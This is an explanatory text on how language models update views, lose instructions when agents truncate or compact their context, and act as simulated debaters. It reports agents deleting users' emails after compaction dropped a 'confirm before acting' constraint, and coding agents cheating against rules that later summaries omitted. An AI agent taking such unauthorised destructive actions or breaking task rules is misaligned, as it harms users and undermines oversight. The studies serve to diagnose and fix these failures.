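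Xu, Xu and colleagues distinguish knowing when to update, when to keep the current view, and what to ignore. A model that ignores a decisive study fails to update when it should. One that abandons a well-supported view because someone keeps objecting fails to keep it when it should. If a long but irrelevant zoning report changes the model's view of the car ban, it has failed to ignore what it should. We can't tell from a single shift percentage which of these failures has happened, or whether the model has failed at all.

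Moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer, but we can still check whether a model is consistent. Geng and colleagues' opposing assistant always argued against the model's first answer. Suppose such a debate reverses the model's position on the car ban, whichever side it starts on. Its final position then depends on which side the opponent was told to take, even though the arguments available on each side are the same in both cases and can't justify both conclusions.

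The debate prompt told the model that the other assistant would start with an opposing view, so, for the reasons given in the previous section, it should have changed its position only if the objections were better than it expected. GPT-5 changed its position often enough to suggest that it changes its mind too easily, but a proper test would start the same model on each side of the same dilemmas and compare its final positions.

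The case for holding firm is strongest when the person arguing stands to gain from the change. A safety rule that an assistant drops after ten rounds of discussion offers little protection against someone willing to argue that long. On an ordinary policy question, the same firmness would make the assistant useless for weighing new evidence. Geng's article raises the question of which beliefs should stay fixed and which should be free to move. Developers can't answer this from the shift percentages. They have to decide it separately for different kinds of question, then test whether the model moves on the right ones.

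## What does an agent forget when its context window fills?

An agent can lose track of an instruction that is still in its context window because the model uses the surrounding text poorly. It can also lose an instruction that has left the window and can no longer affect the answer. Recent models are good at finding a fact in a long context, so the second problem is probably the more serious one now.

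An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model requests, such as reading a file or deleting an email. The results of these actions go into the model's context, so an agent can fill the context window much faster than a person chatting with a model.

### Text that is in the window but poorly used

The best-known evidence that models use information in the middle of their context less well comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu, Kevin Lin and colleagues, 2024), though it is now mostly of historical interest. The paper tested models on questions accompanied by 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the passage came first or last and lower in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no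 passages and 88.3% with only the right one. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the middle, its accuracy could fall below the 56.1% it achieved with none.

Some later studies with much longer inputs did not find this effect. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) suggested that the results differ because the effect depends on how much of the window the input fills. They placed a short relevant passage at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text and varied the total length from 6% to 100% of the window. They tested six open models with windows of between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

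Passages in the middle were at the greatest disadvantage when the input filled up to about half of the window. In fuller windows, accuracy for passages at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy for passages at the end held up. Accuracy therefore rose the closer a passage was to the end, instead of following a U-shape. This is bad for agents because the user's instructions are often at the start.

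These windows are small by current standards, and half of a million-token window is 500,000 tokens. Veseli and colleagues suspect that the U-shape comes from training mostly on short texts. If so, the turning point may depend more on the length of those texts than on the advertised limit, and it might not be at 50% in newer models.

The same study suggests that position mainly affects whether a model finds the text. Each passage came with two true-or-false questions, one about a stated fact and one that required combining that fact with others. When a model got the stated fact right, it also answered the reasoning question correctly 72% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. When it got the fact wrong, it did so only 35% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Position also affected a model's reasoning much less once it had found the fact.

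*Lost-in-the-Later* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern in short contexts. The researchers gave six models up to 50 single-fact sentences about a topic, asked for an account of the topic, and checked which sentences the answer drew on. The models used the first quarter of the sentences most and the last quarter least. Shuffling the sentences for 450 questions changed this pattern by only about 5%, which suggests that it wasn't mainly due to the original order of the sentences, which came from Wikipedia and may have put the main points first.

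The results may differ in direction because the tasks differ. Veseli and colleagues' questions each had one right answer somewhere in the text, whereas an open request lets the model choose what to include. A model that works through the sentences in order and stops when its answer seems long enough will neglect the last ones, even if it could easily find them. Models did use the whole context more evenly when told to, which fits this explanation, but asking them to reason step by step did not have that effect.

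Newer models are much better at finding text by its content. *The Position Curse*, by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), reports that the leading models score close to the maximum on many tests of this ability. For example, in an experiment in *Context Compaction Theory*, by Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had 15,000 web addresses in its context, about 500,000 tokens, and had to judge whether particular addresses were in the list. It was wrong on 2% of the questions.

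Finding text by its place in a sequence is harder. Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 27% of the time when Zhang and colleagues asked it for the second-to-last letter in a list of four without letting it reason first. Models of moderate size almost always gave the correct length of such lists, so the problem isn't counting. Written reasoning raised the accuracy of one open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 63% to 94% on such tasks but didn't help the smallest models. An agent told to go back to "the version before last" could therefore choose the wrong draft even though every draft is in its window.

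### Truncation

The simplest way to make room in a full window is truncation, or deleting some of the text. Tirmazi and colleagues describe several versions in use. OpenAI's Assistants API offered one mode that kept only the most recent messages and another that dropped messages from the middle. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, can drop the oldest messages first.

Dropping the oldest text has the same effect as an extreme recency bias. In the earlier car-ban example, a model that slightly favoured the ban read one argument for it and one against, each worth 2 bits, and should have ended at 59% support in either order. If truncation removes the earlier argument, support falls to 26% when the argument in favour came first and rises to 85% when it came second. Training the model to weigh its context evenly would not help, because one of the arguments is no longer in the context.

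Truncation does less harm when the agent can recover the deleted material. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, can delete the results of old actions while keeping a record of the actions. The agent can then rerun a command to recover a deleted file listing, but it has no equivalent way to recover a deleted instruction from the user.

### Retrieval from a store

An agent can also keep its full history outside the window and copy back whatever seems useful. An influential early design comes from *Generative Agents*, in which Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) built a simulated town whose characters were run by a language model. Each character had a growing list of memories, far too long to include in every request. The program scored each memory and put the highest-scoring ones into the context:

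score = recency + importance + relevance

Here "recency" means time elapsed, not position in the context. Each memory's recency score starts at 1, and the program multiplies it by 0.995 for every simulated hour since it last retrieved the memory. The model rates each memory's importance from 1 to 10, with brushing one's teeth near the bottom and a break-up near the top. Relevance is how similar the memory is in meaning to the current situation, which the program measures by comparing numerical representations of the two. The program rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1 and weights them equally.

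After h hours, recency before rescaling is 0.995ʰ:

| Time since last retrieval | Recency |
|---|---:|
| 1 hour | 0.995 |
| 1 day | 0.89 |
| 1 week | 0.43 |
| 30 days | 0.03 |

A memory's recency score halves about every 138 hours, or just under six days. Importance and relevance don't decay, so an old memory can still score highly if it is important and relevant to the situation.

A side constraint could still be left out of the context. Suppose an assistant with this kind of memory has stored the instruction "Ask me before deleting anything", with an importance of 0.8. The user now asks it to tidy the inbox, and the instruction's relevance to that request is 0.5. A note from an hour ago that the inbox is full of newsletters has an importance of only 0.2 but a relevance of 0.9. Without the rescaling, the note scores about 2.10. The instruction scores 2.19 if the program last retrieved it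 a day ago, but 1.73 if that was a week ago. If there is room for only one of them, the assistant will see the instruction in the first case but not in the second, even though the user has not withdrawn it.

Retrieving a memory also makes it count as recent, so memories in regular use stay near the top of the ranking while neglected ones fall. This is sensible for a simulated person's recollections, but a rule about deletion is rarely needed and must still apply when it is.

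A complete record also helps little if the agent doesn't consult it. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents save their whole history to a file before each compaction, and the summary included the file's location. On a benchmark where agents reproduce machine-learning papers, this made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. One likely difficulty is that an agent has no reason to look in the file until it suspects something is missing.

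### Compaction and the deleted inbox

Most current agents rely mainly on compaction. When the context reaches a set length, the program asks a model to summarise the work so far, and the agent carries on from the summary. The next compaction summarises that summary and the work done since.

The program could instead write a new summary from the full record for each request, but this would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of an 800,000-token history and a 100,000-token summary at Claude Fable 5's prices. Reading the history would cost $8 and writing the summary $5. At 65 tokens a second, the writing alone would take about 26 minutes.

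In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, reported on X that her OpenClaw agent had deleted emails from her inbox and that she had to run to her Mac mini to stop it. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can act on a user's accounts. Yue had told the agent to "confirm before acting", but by her account, compaction had removed that instruction.

A single report can't establish the cause, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same pattern in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, with the constraint "don't act until I tell you to." The context was compacted once it passed 100,000 tokens. They then used a scripted message such as "continue" to prompt the agent to go on, without authorising any deletion.

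The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted some in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary had dropped the constraint in 28 of those 30. By itself this doesn't show that losing the constraint mattered, because the summary dropped it in most of the other sessions too. The comparison we need is between the sessions that kept it and those that lost it:

| Constraint in the summary | Sessions | Sessions with deletions | Share |
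|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kept | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| Dropped | 75 | 28 | 37% |

This is better evidence than the rise from 0 to 30, because the message telling the agent to continue arrived only after compaction and could itself have caused some deletions. The gap is still less certain than 100 sessions would suggest, because the sessions came from 20 random starting points with five versions of the message each and were probably not fully independent.

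When the user's first message after compaction repeated the constraint, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Other changes in the summary may have caused the remaining deletions. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, so a reminder to wait conflicted with the task as summarized.

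### Which instructions survive a summary

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 side constraints in long conversations, coding and tool-use sessions, and web research. They usually added the constraint to the user's first message, in a history of about 100,000 tokens. Another model judged whether the compacted version still contained the constraint.

The compaction methods kept 17% of the constraints on average, but the results varied widely. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none, as expected when the constraint is at the start. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer histories, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the type of session and the prompt. All the methods performed worst on chat histories, which the researchers had each assembled from more than a hundred separate conversations on similar topics. A constraint stated once in the first of these conversations is easy to mistake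 for part of a finished exchange, so these results are closer to a stress test than to ordinary use.

Histories that included constraints from the beginning avoid this problem. The researchers found 126 such constraints in software bug reports and feature requests that coding agents had worked on. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, because some agents had restated the constraint while working.

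In the tool-use sessions, the better methods kept about 90% of constraints when the history was only 10,000 tokens long, and the share declined as the history grew. Stating that a constraint was important, or that it applied for the rest of the session, improved retention. With one combination of model and prompt, these additions raised it from 9.1% to 24.1%. Repeating a constraint also helped, though with little further gain after 30 turns.

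Constraints near the end of the history usually survived more often than those near the start, except in the tool-use sessions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the request for a summary, which comes immediately after the history. When they halved the history to 50,000 tokens, constraints at the start and in the middle survived more often but those at the end did not, as a distance effect would predict. Tao and colleagues found the opposite tendency when models wrote about a topic, so summarising does not favour the same end of the text in every task.

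The type of instruction also matters. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding-agent sessions that each included at least one compaction. They used one language model to extract 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, and another to check whether the next summary contained them.

| Type of instruction | Example | Dropped |
|---|---|---:|
| Feature requirement | "Add a search box" | 6.2% |
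| How to work | "Run the tests after every change" | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | "Don't touch the login code" | 36.8% |

The examples are invented. Summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as feature requirements. Wang and colleagues also found that constraints on how the system reaches an answer or action were retained least often. A plausible reason is that a summary is meant to help the agent continue the task, and the agent can do that without knowing what to leave alone.

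Overall, the summaries in these real sessions kept 81% of the constraints, or about 75% according to a judge from a different model family, compared with 17% in Wang and colleagues' tests. The real sessions used different models and a different agent program, and more than a third of their constraints were feature requirements, which summaries tend to keep. So the two figures don't contradict each other, but neither can be used to estimate how often compaction fails in general.

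Compaction could change a model's stated position in a similar way. If an agent summarises a long discussion of the car ban, the summary may keep the conclusion but lose the reasons, or keep the latest arguments better than the early ones. The model would then show an order effect even if it weighed everything in the summary evenly. These experiments tested instructions, not opinions, so we can't estimate from them how large such an effect would be.

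### Good scores with missing rules

An agent can forget its rules without doing any worse at its task. Salle and colleagues ran agents on three sets of long tasks and triggered compaction when the context reached a set length, between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the two GPT models they tested averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run. At the highest, runs averaged two or fewer.

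The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows, barely changed across this range. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, was less robust. On the paper-reproduction benchmark, it scored 0.38 with compaction at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. The researchers used only three papers and two runs per setting, so they could have missed a modest decline in the other models.

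To test whether rules survive compaction, the researchers had agents rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour. The instructions contained three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summaries written at the first compaction omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules. That rose to 1.93 by the tenth compaction and 2.65 by the thirtieth, even though the compaction prompt called for constraints that should persist.

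Once a summary omits a rule, later summaries can't recover it, so some omissions are bound to accumulate. But the curve may also rise because different models contribute to different parts of it. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4's lacked 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6's lacked 0.51. If the runs with many compactions came mostly from the GPT models, the average would rise even if no model got worse over time.

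The scores hold up because the agent's work is on disk. After compaction, it can reread its code, run the program and see what remains to be done. But the rules were only in the original instructions. A test that only checks whether the finished program works won't detect that an agent has forgotten it was not allowed to use the internet.

In these experiments, agents that broke a rule had begun to do so before the first compaction, so forgetting the rules did not start the cheating. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead cause the forgetting, since an agent already breaking a rule has little incentive to write it into the summary.

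### What the theory of compaction proves

A short summary cannot keep all the information in a long history, however good the summariser. Tirmazi and colleagues show how to calculate the limit for a given set of questions by treating compaction as a message between two people. Alice knows the whole history and sends Bob a message of limited length. Bob then has to answer a question that Alice did not know in advance, using only the message. In an agent, Alice corresponds to the model call that writes the summary, and Bob to a later call that reads it.

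Their main theorem is

shortest summary that allows error ε = shortest message that allows error ε

The proof relies on both problems having the same two steps. The first step turns a history into a message, and the second uses that message and a question to produce an answer. Any method for one problem therefore also works for the other, with the same message length and the same errors. Computer scientists have studied such messages for decades under the name of one-way communication complexity, and the theorem lets us apply their results to compaction.

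Suppose an agent has listed the 1,000 software packages that a project uses, out of a million that exist. Later, the user may ask whether the project uses any particular package. To answer every such question correctly, the summary has to identify the exact set, which takes at least

N × log₂(U/N) = 1,000 × log₂(1,000,000/1,000) ≈ 10,000 bits

where N is the number of packages used and U the number that exist. Writing out a 20-bit code for each package takes 20,000 bits. Even a perfect summariser could therefore save no more than half.

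The researchers also prove that writing a new summary can take less space than selecting pieces of the old text. Suppose there are 1,024 possible items, each with a 10-bit name, and the agent must remember exactly which ones it has seen. A new summary can use one yes-or-no bit per item, or 1,024 bits in total. A method that can only keep or delete items, such as truncation, needs up to 10,240 bits, because it has to keep every name if the agent has seen them all.

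The theorem covers a single compaction and assumes that the questions don't depend on what the summary contains. Compacting again can only lose more information. The theorem is about how much information a summary must hold, and it doesn't guarantee that a language model can write or read the shortest possible summary.

Tirmazi and colleagues compared this limit with a real system, using the list of 15,000 web addresses. They told Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8, that the summary would be used only to answer whether particular addresses were in the list. Half of the test addresses were in it. Working from the summary, the model answered 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the questions wrongly in three runs, about the same as guessing. With the full list in the window, it answered 2% wrongly.

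The summaries were about 14,000 bits long and described the general character of the list, such as its many phishing addresses and pages about Quebec. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for remembering which items are in a set, would have had an error rate of

½ × e^(−(ln 2)² × B/N)

where B is the number of bits and N is now the number of addresses. With 14,300 bits, that is about 32%, and no method could guarantee less than about 26%. A summary of this length was therefore bound to cause many errors, but it could have preserved more than it did. By the same formula, a Bloom filter would need about 100,000 bits to match the 2% error rate of the full list, or roughly a seventieth of the list's length.

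Side constraints, by contrast, take up almost no room, so lack of space isn't the reason when compaction drops one. "Ask me before deleting anything" has 31 characters, or 248 bits at eight bits per character, which is less than 2% of one of those summaries.

### A separate list of constraints

One remedy is to store side constraints separately rather than summarize them. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any constraint into a list. After compaction, the program added the list to the end of the summary. The main model and the compaction method stayed the same.

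The researchers measured compliance by asking a model to choose between two responses, only one of which obeyed the constraint. The table gives averages over several compaction methods.

| Type of session | Constraints in the summary | Constraints in the list | Compliance without the list | Compliance with the list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Web research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
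| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

Without the list, compliance was barely above the 50% expected by chance. Asking the summariser to pay special attention to constraints helped much less than the list, and retention on the chat histories was still below 40%. Making the list also takes little time, at most about 13 seconds for a 100,000-token history, because the small model reads only what the user wrote.

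Developers could also train models to write better summaries. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, rewarded a small model when its behaviour after compaction stayed close to what it would have done with the full history. Its scores on two benchmarks were 4.6 and 4.3 percentage points higher than with training on task success alone. But those benchmarks measure task success, which is a poor guide to whether the agent still follows the user's rules.

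A list makes the model much more likely to see a constraint but doesn't guarantee that it will obey. The compliance test put the list immediately before a simple question with two possible answers, where a constraint should have the most influence. In the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions after the user had repeated the constraint. Similarly, reminders of a goal only partly restored it in Dongre and colleagues' conversations.

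A working list would also have to track when the user changes their mind. If it stores an instruction to ask first but misses the later message withdrawing it, the agent will keep asking. Storing the two messages in the wrong order would have the same result. Wang and colleagues tested whether the list kept constraints that were still in force, but not whether it removed withdrawn ones.

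## Can language models stand in for people who argue and change their minds?

Language models can write arguments that people might make, but how simulated people change their minds is weak evidence of how real people would. Simulated partisans often drift towards the view the model gives when it has no assigned role. Their positions can also depend on who speaks first, how the researcher words the question, and whether their context includes their own earlier answers.

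A simulated reasoner is a language model prompted to think, argue or answer as a particular person or kind of person. For a debate on the car ban, the prompt might describe a 52-year-old shopkeeper who has worked in the city centre all her life and dislikes new regulations. The program running the debate adds each speaker's contribution to the context, so anything that changes a model's stated position can also change the shopkeeper's.

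### What researchers use simulated reasoners for

Opinion dynamics is the study of how views spread through a population. Older simulations represent each opinion as a number and update it by a fixed rule, such as averaging it with the neighbours' numbers. In simulations with language models, two agents exchange arguments instead, and the model's reply determines whether an opinion changes. In mock deliberation, a few agents with assigned political views debate a question while the researcher tracks their positions. In a panel of experts, several models discuss a problem with a right answer, such as an exam question, and then vote.

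Reliable simulations would save much of the effort of recruiting and studying people, as Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) point out in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, and this is much of their appeal. A researcher could also rerun a simulated town meeting with a different opening speaker.

A panel of language models is useful if it reaches the right answer, regardless of how it does so, but a simulated town meeting can predict a real one only if its members change their minds roughly as people do.

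### A character made from the context

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chat model as playing a part. The paper focuses on base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. Such a model receives a short description of a character and continues with what that character would plausibly say. As the conversation grows, the new text extends or overrides the description, so a user can lead the model into a part its developers never intended.

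Shanahan and colleagues compare the character a language model plays to the object in a game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A model that hasn't written an object down anywhere only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers, and if the player regenerates that reply, it may name a different one. Similarly, Shanahan and colleagues think that the context at any point fits many possible characters, and that the model's reply comes from a distribution over them.

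*Simulators* (Janus, 2022) makes a similar distinction between a model and its characters, comparing the model to the laws of physics and the characters to objects that move according to those laws. The same model can therefore play people with opposite goals, and a character can disappear when the scene changes.

We can write this role-play account as

p(answer | context) = Σ p(character | context) × p(answer | character, context)

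where the sum runs over all the characters the context allows. Suppose the description of the shopkeeper leaves a 70% chance that she is a firm opponent of the ban and a 30% chance that she is open to compromise. In her first reply, a firm opponent would admit that the air is bad 20% of the time, and a compromiser 80% of the time. If the reply contains this admission, the probability that she is a compromiser becomes

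0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

If it doesn't, the probability falls to 10%. Chance has produced two rather different versions of the shopkeeper before anyone has argued with her. They will probably diverge further, because the first reply stays in the context and affects the next one. A single simulated debate is therefore only one sample of how the debate could go.

On this account, a model plays a character only as long as the text in its context supports it. If compaction removes the shopkeeper's dislike of regulation, or a long debate outweighs it, the model starts playing a different character without warning.

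On this account, chance differences in a consistent model's first words can make its simulated shopkeepers differ from one another, but they shouldn't make the whole group more willing to compromise. The admission appears in 38% of runs, and the average probability of a compromiser over all runs is still 30% (0.38 × 63% + 0.62 × 10%), as the martingale property requires. If simulated shopkeepers reliably drift in one direction, we need another explanation, such as the arguments they read or a bias in the model's weights.

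### Dispositions that persist across contexts

The opposing view is that trained models have dispositions that persist across contexts. After a base model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further by rewarding some answers and discouraging others across a wide range of prompts. If this training favours one side of a question, the preference is in the weights and can affect every character the model plays. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear how well their account holds after such training.

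Taubenfeld and colleagues found evidence that dispositions persist in models from 2023. A model with a neutral description leaned the same way in debate after debate, and its characters drifted towards that leaning. Retraining the model changed where the characters ended up, even when their descriptions stayed the same.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 write life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents, which then debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent's entire description was "You are an American." The agents rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10 before the debate and after every round. The researchers kept these ratings out of the conversation so that they could not influence later answers. They ran each debate 40 times.

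The neutral agent's ratings hardly moved, while the partisan agents moved towards it, mostly in the first round. On three topics, the neutral agent leaned towards the Democratic view, and the Republican agent changed most. On illegal immigration, the neutral agent leaned to neither side, and both partisan agents moved towards the middle.

The partisans drifted in the same direction when the researchers removed the neutral agent, so its persuasion probably wasn't the only cause. Two Republican agents debating only each other also became more moderate.

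The researchers then changed the model's weights. They had a Mistral 7B model answer 100 political questions as a Republican, 20 times each, and trained it on the resulting 2,000 answers. The life stories in the debates stayed the same. All three agents, including the Democrat, rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious than before. On racism, the neutral agent's final rating fell from 8.4 to between 0.4 and 5.1, depending on the training method. This is good evidence that the weights help determine the agents' final positions.

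The context may still explain why simulated debaters drift from their starting positions. The life story stays at the beginning while the debate grows, so a model that gives less weight to distant text will gradually stop answering in character and fall back on the views its training favours. Repeating the life story just before each rating would test this, because the drift should shrink if distance is part of the cause.

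A defender of the role-play account could reply that the neutral American is also a character, and that training has made it very probable before the debate begins. On this view, a disposition is a strong starting probability that enough text could outweigh. The two accounts would then disagree mainly about how much text that takes, which may vary by question.

### When agents speak in turn

In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025), three agents, one neutral, one Republican and one Democrat, made opening statements, debated for ten rounds and summed up. Another model scored the speaker's attitude in each contribution from 1 to 7. The researchers tried all six speaking orders.

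The speaking order made a statistically significant difference on abortion, climate change and gun violence. All three agents tended to start further to the right when the Republican spoke first, and further to the left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, their attitudes were about the same regardless of who had spoken first.

Debates with different speaking orders may end in the same place because the announcement that the debate is ending moves the agents there, rather than because a long enough debate cancels the effect of order. When the researchers made this announcement, Republican agents moved further from their opening position, by about twice the distance between that position and their mid-debate average. Without it, they stayed close to the mid-debate average. The twofold figure is an average of ratios, which a few small denominators can inflate.

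Speaking order had a lasting effect in expert panels. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) put one strong model on a panel with two copies of a weaker one. The panels discussed each of 798 multiple-choice questions for four rounds, and the majority vote in the last round decided the answer. The table gives averages over ten pairings of models.

| Who answers | Accuracy | Disagreements won by the strong model |
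|---|---:|---:|
| Weak model alone | 41.3% | – |
| Strong model alone | 62.3% | – |
| Panel, strong model last | 66.4% | 58.8% |
| Panel, strong model first | 68.8% | 79.8% |

The last column covers questions on which the two models gave different answers when answering alone and the panel settled on one of those answers. These were about 45% of all questions, so the gap of 21 percentage points is roughly 9% of all questions. Accuracy changed by only 2.3 points because the strong model's answer is not always right.

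Changing the speaking order also changes the arguments, as in Carro and colleagues' sequential debates, so this first-speaker advantage isn't a pure order effect. The strong model may also be outnumbered when it speaks last, because it has just read contributions from two copies of the same weaker model, which may well agree with each other, whereas it has read nothing when it speaks first. Placing it between the two copies would help to separate these explanations.

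Xu and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which the agents wrote their viewpoints independently, and the viewpoints placed later had more influence. A panel could therefore favour whoever speaks first even if its members give more weight to the text they read last.

A personality prompt also changed the result. When the strong model spoke last, telling it to be less agreeable raised the share of disagreements it won by 9.6 points and the panel's accuracy by 1.6 points. Telling it to be more agreeable lowered them by 11.1 and 5.1 points. This is a useful setting to adjust in a panel, but in a simulation of people, a researcher's description of someone's temperament can decide who wins the argument.

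### Agreement, memory and neighbours

Simulated populations tend to agree, sometimes with the wording of the question. Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, had 140 agents discuss the ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship with all its parts replaced is still the same ship. In each pair, one agent argued for its opinion, and the other could accept, reject or ignore the argument. If the listener accepted, it moved one step towards the speaker on a seven-point scale.

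In one set of runs, 20 agents started at each point on the scale. The population came to agree with the statement under discussion, whether the statement was that the ship stays the same or that it becomes different. This happened with both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Because the same spread of opinions led to opposite conclusions, the consensus reflects the wording of the statement and not a view about ships.

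The agents' opinions also varied less than their number would suggest. Only about 55% of the persuasive statements by Llama agents in these runs were unique, so agents often received the same argument again from an agent playing a different person.

An agent's record of its own opinions affects how readily it compromises. In *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2025), 18 agents discussed in random pairs whether a project should get full, partial or no funding. The table shows the average result after 90 rounds when 16 of the 18 started in favour of full funding and the project had a neutral description.

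| Model and memory | Full | Partial | None or no amount given |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3, no past opinions | 7% | 93% | 0% |
| Llama 3, with past opinions | 28% | 66% | 6% |
| Mistral, no past opinions | 1% | 4% | 96% |
| Mistral, with past opinions | 4% | 21% | 75% |

Llama agents tended to look for a midpoint between their own view and the other agent's. When the context included their past opinions, they tried to stay consistent with those opinions, and more of them kept their original view. Mistral agents often declined to name an amount, so the same starting opinions led to a very different result.

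People remember what they have said, so giving agents a record of their earlier statements seems more realistic. But a record in the context may make a model stick to its earlier answers more or less than memory makes a person stick to theirs. Whether to include the record partly determines how stubborn the simulated people are, though it can look like a technical detail, as can the scoring formula that decides which memories an agent retrieves.

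Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) returned to the ship question in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, placing 100 agents in networks that ranged from fully mixed to fully segregated by opinion. Half the agents began by strongly agreeing that the ship stays the same, and half by strongly disagreeing. Agents running on Llama 3.2 3B moved towards agreement, and did so faster in networks where the two camps mixed more. With Gemma 3 4B, the population stayed split about evenly in every network.

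The researchers then told each agent what its neighbours thought. Gemma's population now moved towards agreement in mixed networks but remained split in the fully segregated one. Someone who had tested only Llama might conclude that contact between camps reduces polarisation, while testing only Gemma without the extra information would lead them to conclude that it has no effect. Both models are small, and the experiment used only one wording of the statement, so the tendency to agree with the question could account for some of the movement.

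### Positions that change in transmission

In a simulated debate, each agent has to put its position into words, and the next agent has to infer that position from the text. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, tested these two steps on their own. They gave a model a proposition, such as raising fuel tax, and one of five stances, and had it write an argument expressing that stance. In a separate call, the same model read the argument and chose the stance it expressed. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each stance on each of 112 propositions.

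With the standard prompts, none of the nine models recovered the original stance more than 70% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 managed 59%, but its results depended heavily on the stance:

| Original stance | Recovered by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---:|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% |
| Agree | 14.7% |
| Neutral | 70.3% |
| Disagree | 13.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% |

Moderate positions often came out as extreme ones. Asking GPT-5.4 to check its work and giving it more room to reason raised the average to 78%, though this exaggeration remained the most common error. The labels may account for some of these errors, because a person could also mistake an argument for "agree" that lists only reasons in favour for strong agreement. A small comparison with human readers, on a single proposition, suggested that both the writing and the reading of the arguments contribute to the errors.

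If agents passed a moderate "agree" along twice and each pass worked like this one, it would stay moderate both times in only about 2% of cases (0.147²). A simulated debate can therefore exaggerate opinions as agents put them into words, while the agents' tendency to compromise brings those opinions closer together. Both effects could go unnoticed if the average opinion stays steady.

This problem also affects measurement. Bandaru and colleagues used a model to read attitudes from the agents' statements, so some of the apparent change in attitude could come from that model rather than from the agents. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked the agents for ratings instead.

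### Do simulated changes of mind resemble human ones?

People who already agree often become more extreme when they talk among themselves. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Labour and Conservative supporters in England discussed government policy, and groups of like-minded people became more polarised. The simulated Republicans instead became less extreme. However, Bandaru and colleagues found that agents from the same party did reinforce one another's views on some topics. The two studies used different models, debate formats and ways of measuring attitudes, so we can't tell which difference explains the conflicting results. Since simulations can produce the human pattern or its reverse, finding the human pattern once is weak evidence that a simulation is realistic.

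*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) directly compared how people and models change their minds in a simpler task. The participants were 110 people and agents running on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each chose between options A and B 100 times, and after every choice saw what both options had paid.

In one task, option A always gave 0 points, while option B gave 1 point 90% of the time and took away 10 points otherwise. In another, each round had an equal chance of giving 9 points for B and nothing for A, or 6 points for A and nothing for B. Each round was random and independent of the others, so there was no reason to give the latest result more weight than earlier ones.

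The models' average choice rates looked similar to people's, but the models followed the latest outcome more closely. In the task with the rare loss, people chose B 71% of the time and the models 74% to 90%, although B loses points on average. In 13 of 16 comparisons, the models chose the option that had just given more points more often than people did.

These figures need a baseline. B was the better option in 90% of rounds in the rare-loss task, so a player who always chose B would match the previous winner about 90% of the time without looking at it. For a player who chooses B with probability b whatever just happened, the expected share of matches is

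0.9b + 0.1(1 − b)

In the task with a single winner per round, the baseline is 50% for everyone. The table compares the baselines with the results. The models received their history either as an ongoing chat or as a full list in every prompt.

| Player | Rare loss: expected | Rare loss: actual | One winner: expected | One winner: actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 67% | 67% | 50% | 58% |
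| Gemini, chat | 78% | 94% | 50% | 100% |
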